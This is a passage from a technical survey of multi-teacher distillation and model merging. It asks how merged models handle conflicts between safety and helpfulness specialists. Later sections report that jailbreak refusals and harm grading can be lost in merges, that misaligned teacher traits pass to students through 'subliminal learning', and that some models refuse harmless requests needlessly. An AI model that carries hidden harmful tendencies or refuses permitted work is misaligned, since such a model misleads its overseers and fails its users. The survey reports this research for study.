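Sun and colleagues replace the label with a measure of how much each specialist's training changed its preferences at the current token. Their method, TrustMOPD, computes the size of the difference between the specialist's log-probabilities and those of the shared checkpoint. It divides this by the specialist's average difference to get a score, because some specialists changed more than others overall. On mathematics prompts, the coding specialist had changed more than the mathematics specialist (6.33 compared with 4.08). The method then raises each score to the seventh power to favor the higher-scoring specialist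 more strongly, so two specialists with scores of 1.5 and 1.0 get weights of 94% and 6%.

TrustMOPD scored 30.04 on the single-skill prompts, nearly as high as hard routing, without labels. With the mixed prompts it scored 30.41, compared with 27.65 for equal weights. But the benchmarks test mathematics, coding and instruction following separately, so they don't measure how well the student handles a request that needs two of these skills at once.

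*MOPD-Router* (2026) tests several ways of setting the weights. Its own proposal, ExpertAlign, compares two directions over the student's 16 most likely tokens:

$$e_i = \log q_i - \log q_{\text{base}}, \qquad d_i = \log q_i - \log p.$$

The vector $e_i$ is what specialist $i$ learned relative to the model it started from, and $d_i$ is the correction it would make to the student. ExpertAlign computes the cosine between $e_i$ and $d_i$, drops every specialist whose cosine isn't positive, and weights the rest by their cosines. This is meant to use a correction only when it reflects the specialist's training rather than some other difference from the student.

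The experiments used mathematics, coding and instruction-following specialists with 4 billion parameters. One set of prompts came with domain labels. The other had none, so for hard routing the team asked another language model to supply them. The scores are averages over nine benchmarks:

| How the teachers are weighted | 1.7B student, no labels | 4B student, no labels | 1.7B student, labels | 4B student, labels |
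|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 34.49 | 47.88 | 35.78 | 48.16 |
| One teacher per prompt | 36.33 | 48.76 | 37.52 | 50.63 |
| By confidence | 34.65 | 48.06 | 37.53 | 50.46 |
| ExpertAlign | 38.58 | 53.76 | 40.19 | 54.58 |

The larger student even beat the specialists, which averaged 52.13 in their own domains. On the labelled prompts, restricting ExpertAlign to the teacher named by the label lowered that student's score by 2.75 points, so the student also benefited from the other teachers. Keeping the weights fixed throughout each response lowered it by 1.97 points. ExpertAlign took 18% more time per token than hard routing.

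These results concern skills, and the formula does little to resolve a dispute over values. The 4-billion-parameter student starts as a copy of the model the specialists came from, so at first $e_i$ and $d_i$ are identical, every specialist has a cosine of 1, and ExpertAlign is plain averaging. If that starting model were neutral between refusing and complying, A and B in the three-reply example would keep equal weights throughout, and the student would move towards the geometric mean. TrustMOPD would do the same if both specialists had moved equally far relative to their averages.

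Confidence is another possible guide. Yin, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *H-OPD*, combine a teacher that sees images with a text-only teacher that reads a description of them. At each token, they compute the entropy $H$ of each teacher's predictions, which is low when a few tokens have most of the probability, and give the image teacher the weight

$$\lambda = \frac{e^{-H_V/\tau}}{e^{-H_V/\tau} + e^{-H_T/\tau}}.$$

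The target is an arithmetic mixture with these weights, and the student learns it through reverse KL. In the paper's tests, $\tau = 0.5$ worked best. In the earlier two-reply example, where A refuses with probability 0.99 and B with 0.30, this setting would give A a weight of 0.75 and a target refusal probability of 0.82. In the three-reply example, A and B are equally confident, so H-OPD would give the plain arithmetic mixture.

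A 2-billion-parameter student averaged 53.5 on eleven benchmarks with H-OPD and 51.1 with the image teacher alone. H-OPD adds both a second teacher and the weighting rule, so this comparison doesn't show how much the rule contributed. Changing $\tau$ between 0.1 and 1.5 moved the score on one mathematics test by at most 0.7 points. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that a confident teacher may be wrong.

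*MOPD-Router* goes further and calls confidence an unreliable signal. Its mathematics teacher was consistently more confident than the others, which gave it extra weight regardless of the prompt. The table only partly supports this criticism, because on the labelled prompts weighting by confidence did about as well as hard routing.

*Every Token Needs Its Own Teacher* (2026) has the teachers vote on each token the student writes. Each teacher supports or opposes the token, and the method chooses a teacher from the majority by comparing KL divergences. The teachers are copies of one model with different extra information, so the majority may well favor the better-informed choice. If the teachers were instead specialists with different aims, two that disagreed would tie, and several capability specialists could outvote the only one trained for safety.

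### Choosing by the correct answer

A program can settle some disagreements by checking the answers. In *Learn from Whoever Is Right*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained specialists in chemistry, materials science and physics and tested them on multiple-choice questions. The specialist in a question's subject was right on only 52.9% of the training questions, while at least one of the three was right on 65.7%. On physics questions, the chemistry specialist was more accurate than the physics specialist.

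In MT-SDPO, every specialist answers each question before training starts, and a program checks the answers. When the student later gets a question wrong, only the specialists that answered it correctly may comment on its attempt. A slowly updated copy of the student reads their comments and any correct attempt by the student. The student then learns to match that copy's token probabilities without seeing the comments. Because each question has one correct option, all the specialists that may comment chose the same option.

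He and colleagues compared this with hard routing by subject. The table shows average accuracy over the three subjects:

| Student | Before this training | Specialist chosen by subject | Specialists with correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 52.35 | 48.52 | 49.79 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.90 | 58.94 | 58.94 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.47 | 64.21 | 67.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.78 | 51.53 | 52.56 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 56.43 | 59.92 | 62.02 |

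Choosing the teacher by correctness did better than choosing by subject for four students and equally well for the fifth. Yet even with teachers chosen this way, only two of the five students ended above their starting scores. The test had just 79 questions per subject. Letting all three specialists comment without checking their answers lowered Qwen3-8B's score to 60.55, below its starting score.

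*Who Teaches Which Token?* (Xu and Zhang, 2026) applies a similar check to parts of an answer. A specialist may teach only if it improves the result on a particular criterion, and its signal goes to the tokens where it disagrees with the student. Putting the same amount of supervision on the wrong tokens did more damage than any other change tried in the paper.

Neither approach settles the question about locks. He et al. say that using their method on tasks without exact answers would require a reliable replacement for the answer key. For refusals, that replacement would be a rule about which requests to refuse, and whoever writes it would have to choose between A and B in advance.

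### The missing token

Even when the routing decision is correct, training can fail if the signal omits the token that matters. Many systems send only a list of the teacher's most likely tokens. Zhang warns that such lists can omit alternatives that the teacher supports. Shen, Chen and Mao (2026), in *When Top-K Misses the Decision*, found a case where the list omitted a token that the teacher rejected.

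They trained a 9-billion-parameter student with two teachers, one specialised in calling tools and the other in answering directly, and sent each example to the appropriate teacher. In this model, a single special token opens a tool call. The tool teacher ranked that token first on all 500 tool prompts they examined. On 500 prompts that called for a direct answer, the response teacher's top 32 tokens held 99.99% of its probability but included the tool-call token on only 0.4% of the prompts. Even its top 256 tokens included it on only about half of them.

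The omission matters because the loss rescales each model's probabilities over the listed tokens to sum to 1. Suppose the response teacher gives two ordinary words 0.6 and 0.4, and the student gives them 0.42 and 0.28 and the tool-call token 0.30. If the list contains only the two words, the student's rescaled probabilities are also 0.6 and 0.4, so the loss is zero even though the student would call a tool 30% of the time. One teacher raised the tool-call token's probability, and the other had almost no direct way to lower it. Counting all unlisted tokens as one extra category, as Liang and colleagues did, would make the loss positive in this example, but Shen and colleagues did not test that.

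The trained student made unnecessary tool calls on 14.2% of prompts that needed a direct answer. To find out whether the omission was a cause, the team added the tool-call token and its exact teacher score back to the response teacher's list:

| Training signal | Unnecessary calls | Required calls made |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's top 32 | 14.2% | 91.5% |
| Tool-call token restored at the first position | 13.5% | 91.5% |
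| Tool-call token restored at every position | 3.7% | 79.1% |
| Another unlikely token added at every position | 13.3% | – |
| Teacher's top 32 and student's top 32 | 7.4% | 87.0% |

Restoring the token at the first position stopped most calls there, but the student then wrote some ordinary text before calling the tool. Most unnecessary calls disappeared only when the token was restored at every position. Adding a different token with a similar teacher probability had little effect, which is good evidence that the missing token mattered and not the length of the list. An audit of Llama-3.1-8B found the same gap. Its response teacher's top 256 tokens never included the token that opens a tool call.

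The repair also suppressed calls that the student should have made. It applied only to prompts for direct answers, but both kinds of prompt use the same weights. Adding the student's own top 32 tokens to the list was a milder remedy and increased training time by 16%.

Which student is best depends on how much weight each type of error gets. Shen and colleagues compared the original student, the one trained on both lists and three trained with modified losses under different weightings of the two error rates. When a missed call counted two or four times as much as an unnecessary one, the original student did best. When the two counted equally, or unnecessary calls counted more, the student trained on both lists did best.

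## Are conflicting values averaged, arbitrated or silently dropped?

Benchmarks can count unnecessary tool calls because most prompts either need a tool or don't. When two specialists disagree about whether to refuse a prompt, there may be no agreed right answer, but a developer can still test how the merged model responds to it.

### How to tell the outcomes apart

In the lock-picking example, the safety specialist refuses 90% of the time and the helpfulness specialist 10%. Suppose half of the test prompts are about the user's own lock and half about somebody else's. A tester sends each prompt to the merged model many times and might see any of these refusal rates:

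| Outcome | Own lock | Somebody else's lock | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Arbitrated | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Dropped | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The merged model *averages* conflicting values if its behaviour on the same prompt lies between the specialists'. It may alternate between refusing and complying, or give partial help every time. It *arbitrates* between them if it follows one specialist under a condition the developer can state, such as who owns the lock in a lockpicking request. Changing only that detail in the prompt should then switch the behaviour. It *silently drops* a value if the behaviour disappears but the model's average benchmark score does not fall.

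A tester can't distinguish averaging from arbitration by the overall refusal rate, so they have to repeat individual prompts. Dropping a value can also look like arbitration in which the helpfulness specialist always wins. It is arbitration only if the developer chose that rule and could have stated it beforehand. To show that the merge caused the loss of a value, the tester also needs, for comparison, a student that learned from the safety specialist alone.

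### The case for averaging

Ramé, Couairon and colleagues proposed averaging as a way to balance values in *Rewarded soups* (2023). They trained copies of one model by RL, each with a different reward, and then averaged the weights:

$$\theta(\lambda) = \sum_i \lambda_i\,\theta_i, \qquad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1.$$

The developer can choose the coefficients after training and change them without retraining. In experiments with text, images and simulated movement, the averaged models offered trade-offs close to those from separate RL runs on each mixture of rewards.

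Averaging two specialists' weights should work if each reward falls with the squared distance from its own specialist's weights, at the same rate for both. The best weights for an equal mix of the two rewards are then halfway between the specialists. If the specialists are 1 apart, the halfway model loses 0.25 on each reward, while either specialist loses nothing on its own reward and 1 on the other.

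*Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2025) tested merging for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Some of these aims supported each other and others conflicted. Its merging method did 2 to 5% better than training one model on a mixture of the data. Both studies average scores over whole sets of prompts, so a good score could come from a model that gives intermediate answers or from one that sensibly favors different aims on different prompts.

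Averaging makes sense for matters of degree. If one specialist adds long warnings and the other adds none, a short warning may suit most people. Averaging also spares the developer from having to choose one value over the other.

Some values have no sensible midpoint, though. Revealing half of a password is not a compromise between sharing it and protecting it, and giving half of the instructions for disconnecting a gas pipe may be more dangerous than giving all of them or none. Complying half the time isn't a compromise either, because a user who asks ten times has a 99.9% chance of getting at least one compliant answer.

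### What happened when teams mixed teachers

*Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) comes closest to testing averaging in distillation. It combined two teachers, one adjusted for safety and the other the original model. The student did worse than with the safety teacher alone and fully learned neither that teacher's limits nor the original model's expressiveness. The original model seems to have kept the student close to its original behavior, much as a self-teacher does. The conflict was therefore between learning a new value and staying the same, which is milder than a conflict between two opposed values.

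Teachers can interfere with each other even when they agree on what to do. *DUET* (2026) trained students to stop reproducing material such as the Harry Potter books. In one experiment, three teachers all refused, but one made plain statements, one made polite requests and one was strict. Averaging their scores worked less well than using a single teacher, probably because the teachers favoured different words.

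Averaging weights can also weaken the effects of safety training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) mixed the weights of two instruction-tuned models, each with its own base model. Scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic output, fell towards the base models' level of about 43 to 60%, while hazardous knowledge hardly changed. The paper argues that such a mixture is always at least as safe as the base model. These measurements are consistent with that claim, but the result isn't guaranteed, because an average of two networks can do worse than both.

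### A vote before the merge

A specialist trained on human preferences has already combined many people's values. Annotators usually see two replies and pick the better one, and a reward model learns to score replies from their choices. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when those choices depend on something the reward model isn't given, such as who the annotator is, the learned scores rank replies by *Borda count*, which is how often a reply would beat a randomly chosen alternative.

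Suppose 60% of annotators judge a question about drug doses as clinicians would, and 40% worry about misuse. Each annotator always picks the reply they value more:

| Reply | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Average value | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact dose | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Dose with a warning | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Refusal | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The exact dose wins because it beats each alternative 60% of the time. It is the worst reply for the minority, and the warning would have nearly satisfied both groups, but the comparisons record only which reply people prefer, not how strongly they prefer it.

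Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed estimating a range of scores for each reply instead of a single number. A cautious developer can then choose the reply whose low scores are least bad, which in this example is the dose with a warning. When they tried this on data that mixed judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, it made chatbots harder to trick into harmful answers.

Reflection's procedure for Beam can lose a minority view in another way. Five people labelled each pair of replies, and the team averaged the three labels that agreed most. This removes careless mistakes, but also the labels of two people who disagree for a good reason. The team used the averages to calibrate both its reward model and its automatic judge, so no later merging method could recover the missing view.

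### Beam's written priorities

Reflection wrote a rule for arbitrating between conflicting values before training Beam. *Beam Model Technical Report* ranks the desired behaviours in three tiers. Safety and the model's identity as an AI assistant come first, and no instruction may override them. Accuracy and instruction following come second, and helpfulness comes third.

During distillation, the type of task determined how often each specialist scored the student's answers:

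| Type of task | Agentic specialist | Alignment specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, code, terminal use and search | 100% | 0% |
| Tool use that needs both specialists | 60% | 40% |
| Instruction following, questions about documents and long texts | 50% | 50% |
| Conversation, knowing when to abstain, identity and safety | 0% | 100% |

Beam's training arbitrates conflicts over safety and averages conflicts over instruction following. Which rule applies depends on how engineers categorized the prompt, not directly on how dangerous it is. A risky request categorized as code would go to the agentic specialist, though the safety set did include some dangerous tool calls.

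The merged model kept the habit of abstaining when unsure. On a test that penalises wrong answers more than abstentions, the agentic specialist scored 0.2, the alignment specialist 10.7 and the merged model 11.3.

The result for refusals is more complicated. RL raised the alignment specialist's rate of refusing or redirecting harmful requests by 8.3%, but lowered its rate of answering harmless ones by 10.5%. The merge then lowered the first rate by 4.4% and raised the second by 9.9%. The released model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and answers 81.5% of harmless ones. If each change is relative to the previous stage, the earlier rates were roughly:

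| Stage | Harmful requests refused or redirected | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment specialist before RL | 86% | 83% |
| Alignment specialist after RL | 93% | 74% |
| Merged model | 89% | 82% |

The merged model ended up between the two versions of the alignment specialist, although only the final version scored its answers to safety prompts. It may have copied that version imperfectly, or the agentic specialist may have influenced it through other prompts. The change wasn't necessarily harmful, since RL with five harmful requests for every harmless one may have made the alignment specialist too cautious.

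Some of the conflict between safety and helpfulness may also come from poor judgement. When Reflection enlarged the alignment specialist from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters without changing the data, unnecessary refusals fell by 48.7%. Its success rate on harmful requests fell by only 3.1%.

Reflection also looked for "split-braining", in which superficial cues make a merged model switch between its teachers' behaviours. When the team put hard reasoning problems inside conversational prompts, reasoning did not get significantly worse. But small changes to the prompt, such as a different output format, sometimes had no effect until stronger cues made the prompt look like a conversation. The cues that trigger a specialist's behaviour may therefore differ from the conditions the developers specified. The same method could test whether a model answers a harmful request differently when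 the request looks like a coding task.

### Solar Open 2 and conflicts between teachers

Solar Open 2's developers used hard routing and no separate reward, so each prompt's label alone decided whether the safety, abstention or human-preference specialist taught the student. These specialists could easily disagree, for example if people prefer a confident answer when the abstention specialist would admit uncertainty.

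*Solar Open 2 Technical Report* gives no results for refusal or abstention and doesn't compare the merged model with its specialists. In a blind comparison on 835 turns of Korean conversation, judges preferred Solar Open 2 on 44.1% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 26.6%. Solar's largest leads were in alignment, honesty and safety. These results are encouraging, but they can't show whether the safety specialist's behaviour survived merging, because they compare Solar with another company's model.

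*Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proposes a rule that compares the student's probability for each token with every teacher's. Training makes the token more likely if all the teachers give it a higher probability than the student does, and less likely if they all give it a lower one. When the teachers disagree, training follows the teacher for the prompt's domain, unless the update would go against another teacher by more than a small margin. In that case the student gets no update for that token.

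This rule protects skills, but it can leave a conflict between values unresolved. Suppose the student refuses a prompt with probability 0.5, the safety teacher with probability 0.9 and the helpfulness teacher with probability 0.1. Even if the prompt belongs to the safety teacher, the rule blocks the update because the helpfulness teacher's refusal probability is well below the student's. The student then keeps the refusal rate of its starting checkpoint.

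### Rules that conflict, and people who disagree

Written priorities can be ambiguous. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve leading models on more than 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between two legitimate values. The models behaved very differently from one another in over 70,000 of them, and strong disagreement often pointed to contradictions or gaps in the developers' written rules. When the rules leave such a gap, sending the prompt to a "safety" teacher leaves the decision to whatever that teacher happened to learn.

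*Pluralistic alignment* is the study of how a model should serve people whose values differ. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three aims. A model can present several reasonable views in one answer, adopt a particular perspective on request, or give each answer as often as people in a population would.

The last aim resembles the arithmetic mixture that forward KL produces, with each specialist weighted by its group's share of the population. Adopting a perspective on request is a form of arbitration in which the prompt states which perspective to use. A model needs separate training examples to learn to present several views in one answer, because two specialists that each argue for one view may give such an answer almost no probability. Presenting several views also works better for opinions than for refusals, since a model can describe two views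 of a tax but can't both reveal and withhold a password.

*Modular Pluralism* (Feng et al., 2024) avoids merging by keeping small models trained on different communities' texts separate and letting a larger model draw on them. This preserves a minority community's model, although the larger model still determines how it is used.

### When safety disappears in a merge

Hammoud and colleagues tested several popular merging methods in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024) and showed that merging can pass on a model's poor safety along with its skills. To address this, they treated safety as another skill. They generated examples of safe behaviour and included them in the data used to choose the merging coefficients.

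In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) merged two kinds of safety specialist. One graded how harmful medical prompts were, from 0 to 3. The other refused *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. Both started from the same 1-billion-parameter model.

| Model | Correct harm grades | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless requests not refused |
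|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Grading specialist | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusal specialist | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Plain average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE followed by TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

The merged models kept most of their refusals but almost completely lost the ability to grade harm. Random guessing would get about 25% of the grades right, so the models probably often gave no grade. A developer who tested only jailbreaks would have considered all of these merges successful.

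The specialists' task vectors were almost at right angles, so directly opposed changes don't explain the loss. But the refusal specialist had trained on 262,000 examples and the grading specialist on 9,000, and the refusal specialist's changes were four to five times as large in each layer. TIES resolved 73.5% of their sign conflicts in favor of the refusal specialist, so training set size in effect determined which kind of safety the merged model kept.

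Choudhary and colleagues then trained the refusal specialist on only 9,000 examples. DARE followed by TIES now kept more grading (20.0%) and far fewer refusals (29.2%). The plain average and TIES still lost almost all the grading, so the amount of data can't fully explain the loss. All the merges gave both specialists equal weight, and different weights might have preserved more of both behaviours.

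Choosing a merge by its average score can also remove refusals, as the experiments by Kozodoi and colleagues on training length show. These are the percentages of harmful requests that merged 4-billion-parameter specialists refused:

| Merging method | Usual training length | Five times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 25.5% | 6.0% |
| Greedy soup | 23.0% | 7.0% |
| Task arithmetic | 42.0% | 44.0% |
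| TIES | 53.5% | 64.0% |
| DARE followed by TIES | 53.5% | 61.5% |

Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that the greedy soup may leave out the safety specialist because it selects models by accuracy. They also conclude that longer training, which makes TIES merges more accurate, strengthens refusals too, but their 2-billion-parameter model is an exception. Its TIES merges refused 36.0% of harmful requests at the usual training length. They were most accurate at 1.5 to 3 times that length, where refusals fell from 27.0% to 16.5%. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would have chosen a model that refused fewer harmful requests. The study doesn't measure unnecessary refusals, so a higher refusal rate isn't always better.

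Distillation can transfer safety more selectively. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher that refused nearly everything, including almost all of 805 harmless instructions. Its students became safer without copying these needless refusals. The result also depends on whose answers the student trains on. In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), a student trained on its own answers became nearly as robust as a teacher with safety built into its pretraining. Training on the teacher's answers instead could leave the student less robust than ordinary safety training would.

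### Do refusals get too little weight?

Refusals are usually short, so a loss that averages over all tokens may give them little weight. In the alignment specialist's supervised fine-tuning, safety examples made up 1.62% of the examples but only 0.18% of the tokens. Beam's distillation loss also averages over all tokens in a batch. The low weight on refusals is an inference from how the loss works, and no study has measured its effect in a merge.

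Suppose the student refuses with probability 0.1, the safety specialist refuses with probability 0.9, and the first token decides which answer follows. The reverse KL divergence at that token is 1.76 nats. A mathematics answer of 10,000 tokens, with a divergence of 0.04 nats at each, adds 400 nats to the total loss, more than 200 times as much as the refusal decision.

However, the size of the loss is only a rough guide to how much the student learns. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that tokens on which teacher and student agree contribute little gradient, so training concentrates on the tokens where they differ. The many small corrections in mathematics may also partly cancel out, while the refusal examples all push in a similar direction. Beam kept most of its specialist's refusals even though its loss was averaged over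 tokens. A low token share is therefore a reason to test refusals separately.

### Can a mathematics teacher pass on its values?

Sending safety prompts to the safety specialist may not keep the other specialists' values out of the student. Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained only on those numbers also came to prefer owls. They called this effect *subliminal learning*. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) notes that harmful tendencies can spread in the same way, even after filtering has removed every visible trace of them.

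The effect is strongest between closely related models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many pairs of small models on number sequences. A run counted as a success if the student's preference for the chosen animal exceeded that of every control student:

| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise in successful runs, in percentage points |
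|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |

Shared origin is therefore not necessary, but it makes a large difference. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests that the student learns a fixed shift in its internal activity that reproduces the teacher's bias. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, but Tang and colleagues also found it when they trained all the weights.

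On-policy distillation doesn't prevent this transfer. In another of Tang and colleagues' experiments, the student wrote ordinary text, and a filter removed any text that mentioned the animal the teacher preferred. The teacher only scored the tokens, but its preference still passed to the student. Removing the teacher's scores for animal names from the loss greatly weakened the transfer but didn't stop it when both models had the same origin.

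Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested more serious traits in models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They trained a teacher to give harmful answers, then had it score a student's replies to harmless prompts. The student became more strongly misaligned than it did after supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's own replies. The choice of prompts affected how much misalignment transferred, but the teacher determined which kinds of task it affected most.

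This matters for merging because the specialists and the student usually come from the same checkpoint. If RL on mathematics made a specialist less willing to refuse, it might pass on some of that tendency even when scoring the student only on mathematics. This could explain the drop in Beam's refusals during distillation, but nobody has tested it. The risk may be small in practice, because the experimenters deliberately gave their teachers strong biases. Askin and colleagues also found that an aligned teacher could restore alignment, so the safety specialist may undo much of the damage. A developer could check by distilling only the capability specialists and comparing the student's refusals with those of the starting checkpoint.

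### The missing experiment

No published study from 2026 appears to have distilled two specialists with deliberately opposed values into one student and repeated the same prompts to see whether the values are averaged, arbitrated or dropped. *Open-MOPD* measured disagreement only between capability specialists. Choudhary and colleagues merged weights, and their specialists had different tasks rather than opposite views on the same request. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) describes a teacher with two preferences, one for an animal and one for a plant, but a student can easily adopt both.

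A direct test could use the lock-picking prompts. Two specialists, trained equally from the same checkpoint, would learn opposite refusal habits. One student would learn from both specialists on every prompt, a second would learn from one or the other depending on who owned the lock, and two more would each learn from a single specialist. The testers would then repeat each prompt with only the lock's owner changed, and measure refusals separately from the average score.
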